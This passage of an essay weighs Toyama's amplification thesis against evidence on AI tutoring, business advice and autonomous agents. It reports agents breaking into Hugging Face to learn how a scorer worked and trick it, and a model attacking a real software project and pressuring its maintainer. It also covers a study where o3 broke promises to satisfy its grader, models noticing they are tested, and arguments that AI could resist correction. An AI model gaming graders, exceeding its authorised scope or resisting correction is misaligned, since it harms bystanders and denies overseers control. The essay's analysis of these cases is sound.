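This is better evidence for Toyama than most of his own cases, because the researchers measured performance before anyone had the assistant. They also looked for the reason and found that strong and weak owners seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose to follow. A multiplier greater than one can't explain why the weaker owners lost money. Toyama's broader statement, that even the best technology doesn't lead to good results where human forces are dysfunctional, comes closer to explaining it.

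Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, offer a way to reconcile such results. They separate prediction (working out how likely various outcomes are) from judgment (deciding how much each outcome is worth). Weaker workers catch up when the main difference between workers is in prediction, as in the call centre, because AI does the predicting. When workers differ in judgment, AI helps those who can pick out its better suggestions. They cite an experiment by Roldán Monés at a university debating competition, in which using generative AI made the stronger debaters 12 per cent more likely to win and changed little for the weaker ones.

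The distinction does not fit the Kenyan case well. An owner who wonders whether a discount will bring in customers is trying to predict something, and presumably nearly all the owners valued higher profits. If the weaker owners lost money because neither they nor GPT-4 could predict which advice would work in their business, a better system might close the gap between them and the stronger owners.

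### AI tutors

Students in tutoring trials usually sit the final test without the AI, so these trials test whether it has left them more able on their own, as a tutor should. In a call centre, the work people do with the tool is what counts. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that gave only tutor-style guidance avoided this harm.

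Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classrooms used the company's AI tutor in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and scores there rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms. Students who started with stronger mathematical skills gained more, with each extra standard deviation of initial skill adding 0.195 to the effect. If this relationship is linear, students who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while those who started one below gained about 0.06.

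Toyama would have predicted this pattern. The opposite happened in Linden's after-school trial in India, where the weakest pupils gained most from software that reviewed familiar material. Google had hoped to help students who start behind, and suspects that motivation, reading and digital literacy are the main barriers for them.

People also did much of the work. Teachers planned the lessons, wrote the opening prompts, put students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, and each school had a monitor who charged the devices and dealt with faults. Google describes the programme as "not a technological fix". In focus groups, though, teachers said using Gemini had expanded their knowledge and given them new ways to teach familiar topics. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, so this is a small sign of AI supplying capacity to teachers.

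The Tennessee trial lasted two years and covered 18 middle schools. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy, a practice site, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued with their usual teaching and software. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI. In the second year, 96 per cent of the students whose messages the researchers analysed tried the tutor, but the median student wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The effect did not clearly vary with students' starting scores, but the trial could rule out only large differences. It also covered only students whom schools had placed in remedial classes.

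Differential motivation explains the low use well. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, and the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, 69 per cent of students reached the 12 hours of use that Google had requested, and nearly all messages were about mathematics. Teachers there had built the lesson around the conversation with the tutor. Motivation seems to depend partly on how a school organises the work, and that organisation is also a human force in Toyama's sense.

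Two university trials of AI gave opposite results. In a randomised trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), cited in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), students did worse with AI tutoring built into their courses. Li, Bray and colleagues' own trial enrolled 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed their own AI tools and introduced them, at random, either immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on supervised exams by 0.32 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers excluded classes whose exams did not prevent AI use, a decision they had not preregistered.

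Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to the instructors' knowledge of their own students, and contrast their approach with the centrally designed tools in earlier trials, including Liu's. This explanation would fit Toyama's view, since it makes the benefit depend on capable teachers. But every AI class in their trial was meant to use its instructor's own design, so they can't show that the same classes would have done worse with a standard tool.

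*StudentBench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether AI can take a teacher's place. It compares AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and reports equivalent gains from the AI and human tutors. Each AI tutor ran on just two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for teaching them. The AI does a skilled worker's job here. Toyama counts the institutions around people as part of their capacity, so the AI also supplies missing capacity to a student who could never have afforded a tutor. The study doesn't show what would happen with students who avoid the tutor, as many did in Tennessee.

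AI can also help human tutors. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial with 783 tutors, in which a language model suggested what to say during live sessions. Oreopoulos and Low report that students' mastery of topics rose by four percentage points and that the least experienced tutors gained most. As in the call centre, the software gave beginners expert guidance in a job they were already doing.

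### How much the user still has to do

Toyama's best defence is that people must still want to use the tool and be able to judge its output. The Tennessee students often lacked that desire, and the weaker Kenyan owners seem to have lacked that judgement. This defence weakens as AI needs less from its users. An AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal with little human direction, can turn a short request into a finished program or report.

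An invented example shows how this departs from multiplication. Suppose a tool multiplies a person's skill by 1.5 but can also do the whole job alone at a level of 8. An expert with a skill of 10 works with it and produces 15. A beginner with a skill of 2 would produce only 3 that way, so she hands the job to the tool and gets 8. Someone with no skill also gets 8, whereas Toyama's multiplication gives zero. If the tool's own level rises to 20, all three get 20 regardless of skill.

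The beginner gets the full 8 only if she doesn't have to correct the machine's mistakes. When ChatGPT coded a language app for Morozov, he could tell without reading the code whether it produced stories, but he would have found it harder to tell whether it was secure. A shop owner may not find out for months that advice was bad, and by then it has hurt the business. AI is therefore most likely to supply a missing ability where a layman can check the result, or where the agent can reliably test its own work. Where only an expert can spot a mistake, prior skill still matters a good deal.

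Agents also require less motivation from users, since a single request takes less persistence than a long conversation with a tutor. However, a pupil still has to practise algebra to learn it, even if an agent can finish the worksheet. Toyama's defence is therefore stronger for education than for work where only the finished product matters.

His January forecast about the owners of technology could come true even if AI supplies missing skills. If anyone can get a good illustration by asking for one, illustrators can't charge as much for their skill, while the companies that own the systems can charge everyone who uses them. AI could then widen the gap between workers and owners even as it narrows the gap between weak and strong workers.

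## AI as an agent with aims of its own

Toyama also denies that technology can supply intent. In his 2011 paper, he used guns as an example. He wrote that the gun lobby is right that violence starts with a person who wants it, and that its opponents are right that a gun makes the violence easier. But a gun has no target until someone points it. People who fear advanced AI expect it, unlike a gun, to have aims of its own.

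### How training could produce unwanted aims

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a well-known recent statement of that fear. Soares summed up the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking by saying that if powerful AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The systems needn't hate anyone or be conscious. An aim here means only a tendency to keep steering towards some outcome and to change methods when something blocks the way.

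The argument starts from the fact that AI agents pursue goals over many steps. An agent working on a task for days has to choose smaller goals along the way, such as getting access to a file, and its user may never hear of most of them.

The next premise is that training may instil goals nobody intended. Developers repeatedly adjust a modern AI system so that its outputs score better, rather than writing its aims into it directly, and quite different aims can earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a system that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but which had learned to run to the right instead. Nobody could see the difference as long as the coin lay at the right-hand end. Kaste (2025), in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, reported for NPR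 that people who warn of disaster say machine learning has made it harder to align AI with human interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a World Economic Forum podcast that developing AI is like raising a tiger cub without knowing what sort of adult it will become.

Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that a capable enough system can resist correction. A system will usually achieve less of its aim, whatever that is, if people switch it off or retrain it. A system that can plan and understands its situation could therefore behave well while people can change it, and stop when they no longer can. This is the most speculative premise, because it requires a system to foresee correction and be able to prevent it.

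If all this is right, good human intent is no longer enough to ensure a good outcome. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave an early version of this warning in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He argued that training rewards systems for what people can measure, which is often not what they want, and that some systems might learn to seek influence because it helps them score well. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compared such a system to a pupil who cares only about coming top and might break into the teacher's office for the answers, according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026).

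### A term for the agent's own aims

An invented example, not Toyama's, shows where this argument conflicts with the amplification thesis. Let H stand for human intent and capacity together, and m for technology's multiplier. Under the amplification thesis, the outcome is m × H. If m is 1.5, well-meaning and competent people with an H of 10 get 15. Bad intentions make H negative. Since m is positive, the outcome always has the same sign as H, so technology never determines whether the result is good or bad.

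If the technology is an agent with aims of its own, the outcome becomes m × H + A, where A is the effect of what the agent does to pursue those aims. If A is −20, the well-meaning and competent people get 15 − 20 = −5, compared with the 10 they would have got with no technology.

A could also be positive. An AI model that refuses to help a corrupt official does some good that the official didn't want. Toyama could answer that the refusal carries out the intent of the developers who trained the model to refuse, which is often true. But he can't give this answer when the developers didn't want the model's conduct either.

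Toyama has spoken about this kind of danger twice in 2026. In March he told Hindi that, "aside from the rogue AI-type scenarios", the worst aspect of AI is that people don't realise that getting everything they want is bad for them. With that phrase he set the rogue scenarios aside without dismissing them or saying whether they would be worse. The scenario he described is almost the reverse of a rogue one, since an AI that gives people everything they want has to do as they ask.

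In September the Michigan radio station WEMU interviewed Toyama about researchers' fears that AI could end humanity. The headline on MacGregor (2026), *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity*, described him as calling the threat legitimate. The wording is the station's, and it doesn't show which formula he would accept. Someone can take the threat seriously because of what people will do with AI, which would fit m × H, or because of what AI will do without being asked.

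### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI didn't know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company later let staff from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were trading messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

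The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that turned out to be impossible. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it.

Much of this fits the amplification view. People measured success by a score and unintentionally set tasks that could not be completed honestly. OpenAI calls the main model involved "highly persistent", a quality that a company selling agents has good reason to want. On this reading, the attack magnified the flaws in a badly designed test.

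But nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found agents joining it even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so an instruction to score well doesn't fully explain what they did either. The effort also rested on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI hadn't built that check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

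In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view that the incident was a major warning shot. The incident is good evidence that agents can take many steps toward goals their developers did not choose, but weaker evidence that they will resist human control. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but Greenblatt reported that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

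### Claude Mythos 5 and the grader study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

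In October AISI published a follow-up on the model's reasons. Researchers replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, and it attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

Toyama's defenders can point out that the institute had set a hacking task, given the model internet access and switched off some of its safety filters. But the institute did not want the model to attack a stranger, and the model could evidently state the rule it broke. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports the institute's conclusion that harm can come both from deliberate misuse and from agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, so developers may be able to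 reduce such conduct. However, these models also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes it hard to know how they would behave if they thought they weren't.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this problem in training. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a run with no safety training. They taught one copy of each version that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They taught another copy the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

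The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a wider set of coding tests, the model also followed the grader's supposed preference more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test.

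Toyama's thesis is about human intent, and a grader only approximates what its developers want. When the grader conflicted with what the late version had learned about the wishes of OpenAI's leaders, the model usually followed the grader. The thesis can still count this as amplification, since people build the grader and the model magnifies whatever it rewards, but only if every incentive that people set up, even unwittingly, counts as their intent. Under that definition, nothing an AI system did could count against the thesis.

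The experiment is limited evidence of danger, because the researchers planted the beliefs and used model versions without the safety training that companies normally add. Seeking a grader's approval is also very different from seeking power. The researchers worry about what a model that seeks approval will do when the grader is flawed or absent.

### Kaplan's bug and Weyl's corporations

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and has worked on AI since the 1970s, argued in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that computers have no goals beyond their instructions and that any departure from those instructions is a bug. He wrote the essay the day after news of the Hugging Face attack broke, and used the attack as an example. By his account, OpenAI had disabled the model's safeguards and told it to pursue advanced exploitation, and after breaking out, the model showed no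 interest in freedom and went back to finish its assigned task. He concluded that humans would be responsible if someone told an AI to wipe out humanity.

This is close to the amplification thesis, and Kaplan was right that the agents showed no ambition unrelated to their tasks. But he also called their reporting dutiful, and a month later the investigators found that many of the agents had been working on ways to fool the scorer. Calling the conduct a bug doesn't settle the matter, because an ordinary bug does the same wrong thing until someone fixes it, while these agents tried another method when one failed. Engineers need different precautions against agents that look for ways around them.

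In October, Kaplan still rejected the idea of an AI takeover. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) quotes him calling it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI will come alive, realise that people are exploiting it and rise up. He does think agents carry real risks, including to cybersecurity, and compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. The scenario he rejects differs somewhat from Soares's, in which AI doesn't have to come alive or resent anybody.

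The economist Glen Weyl objects to treating AI as a separate being. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence already exists in corporations, democracies and religions, which can do things no individual can. He thinks AI should extend such relationships between people. In his view, engineers who separate AI from people make it dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable.

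Weyl's advice fits Toyama's view that technology should support institutions that already work, but Weyl's comparison with corporations fits it less well. A company can pursue profit in ways that few of its staff would choose, so people have already built things whose conduct isn't simply the sum of their members' intentions. Employees usually keep a company in check because they can object, resign or talk to the police, but a company that relies on AI agents has fewer employees who can do so.

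Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more concerned with control than with whether AI has aims. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that people can keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, because they would trust a system with important tasks only after it had proved reliable in minor ones. The Hugging Face attack raises a problem for this argument, since the agents took access that nobody had granted, but it also partly supports the argument, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies then closed the gaps.

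Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, see the hacking incidents as security failures. In *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), published in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they argue that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from a company to its product. Postman made a similar complaint about clerks who blamed the computer. Gebru and Bender are right that the company remains responsible, but a company can be responsible for something it didn't intend. If Bengio's tiger grows up and mauls a visitor, the zoo is to blame, even though the tiger hasn't amplified anything the zoo wanted.

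### Whether better institutions would be enough

The best reply for Toyama is that A itself depends on human forces. Competition pushes companies to release agents early, and haste leads to careless tests. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its model Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. METR wants companies to investigate how agents' "motives" arise from the conditions of training and use, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations would often lead back to human decisions, which better institutions could make differently. Toyama was already discussing the need for regulation in the University of Michigan School of Information's podcast *Challenges and opportunities for AI* (2023).

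In the invented example, suppose rules and slower work prevent three-quarters of the harm. A shrinks from −20 to −5, and the outcome rises from −5 to 10. This is a large improvement, but it only matches what the same people would have achieved without the technology. Now suppose a more capable system raises m to 2 and would do 100 units of harm if unrestrained. The same safeguards leave 25 units of harm, and the outcome is 20 − 25 = −5 again. Institutions therefore have to improve as fast as the systems do, and by Toyama's own account, human institutions are much harder to scale than technology.

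The amplification view better fits another feared catastrophe, in which a small group uses AI to seize power, because the intent is entirely human. If H is −10 and AI raises m from 1.5 to 10, the harm rises from 15 to 100 without any contribution from A. A reader of Kaplan's essay argued similarly in a comment on Persuasion that an AI that never wakes up could still do great harm as a permanent part of an unaccountable state. But even this case fits only half of the thesis. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse. If AI agents can do their work, the technology has supplied capacity that the dictator lacked.

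Toyama could also revise the thesis. The last sentence of his 2011 paper lists questions for future research, including which human forces a technology amplifies, how those forces interact, and whether the notion of "amplification" itself needs adjustment. Adding A would be one such adjustment. It would keep the multiplier for phones, laptops and most uses of AI but give up the claim that technology never supplies intent, a large concession for a theory that treats people as the only source of direction.

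As answers to Yudkowsky and Soares, all these replies share a weakness. Competition and haste may explain why a company built a system and released it too soon, but they don't explain what the system will do. A careful company could still fail. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what it expects the grader to reward can behave identically throughout training. If so, they get the same scores, and further training has nothing to correct. More time and better motives would help the company look for the difference, but it would still need a method of finding it.

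Toyama might call that method a missing human capacity and say that AI is amplifying its absence. This is a reasonable description, but even the best-run laboratories may not yet have that capacity. He usually advises finding an institution that already does the job well and giving it better tools, which doesn't help if no such institution exists. He also advises building the human capacity first, and for the most powerful agents that would mean learning how to train them safely before building them.
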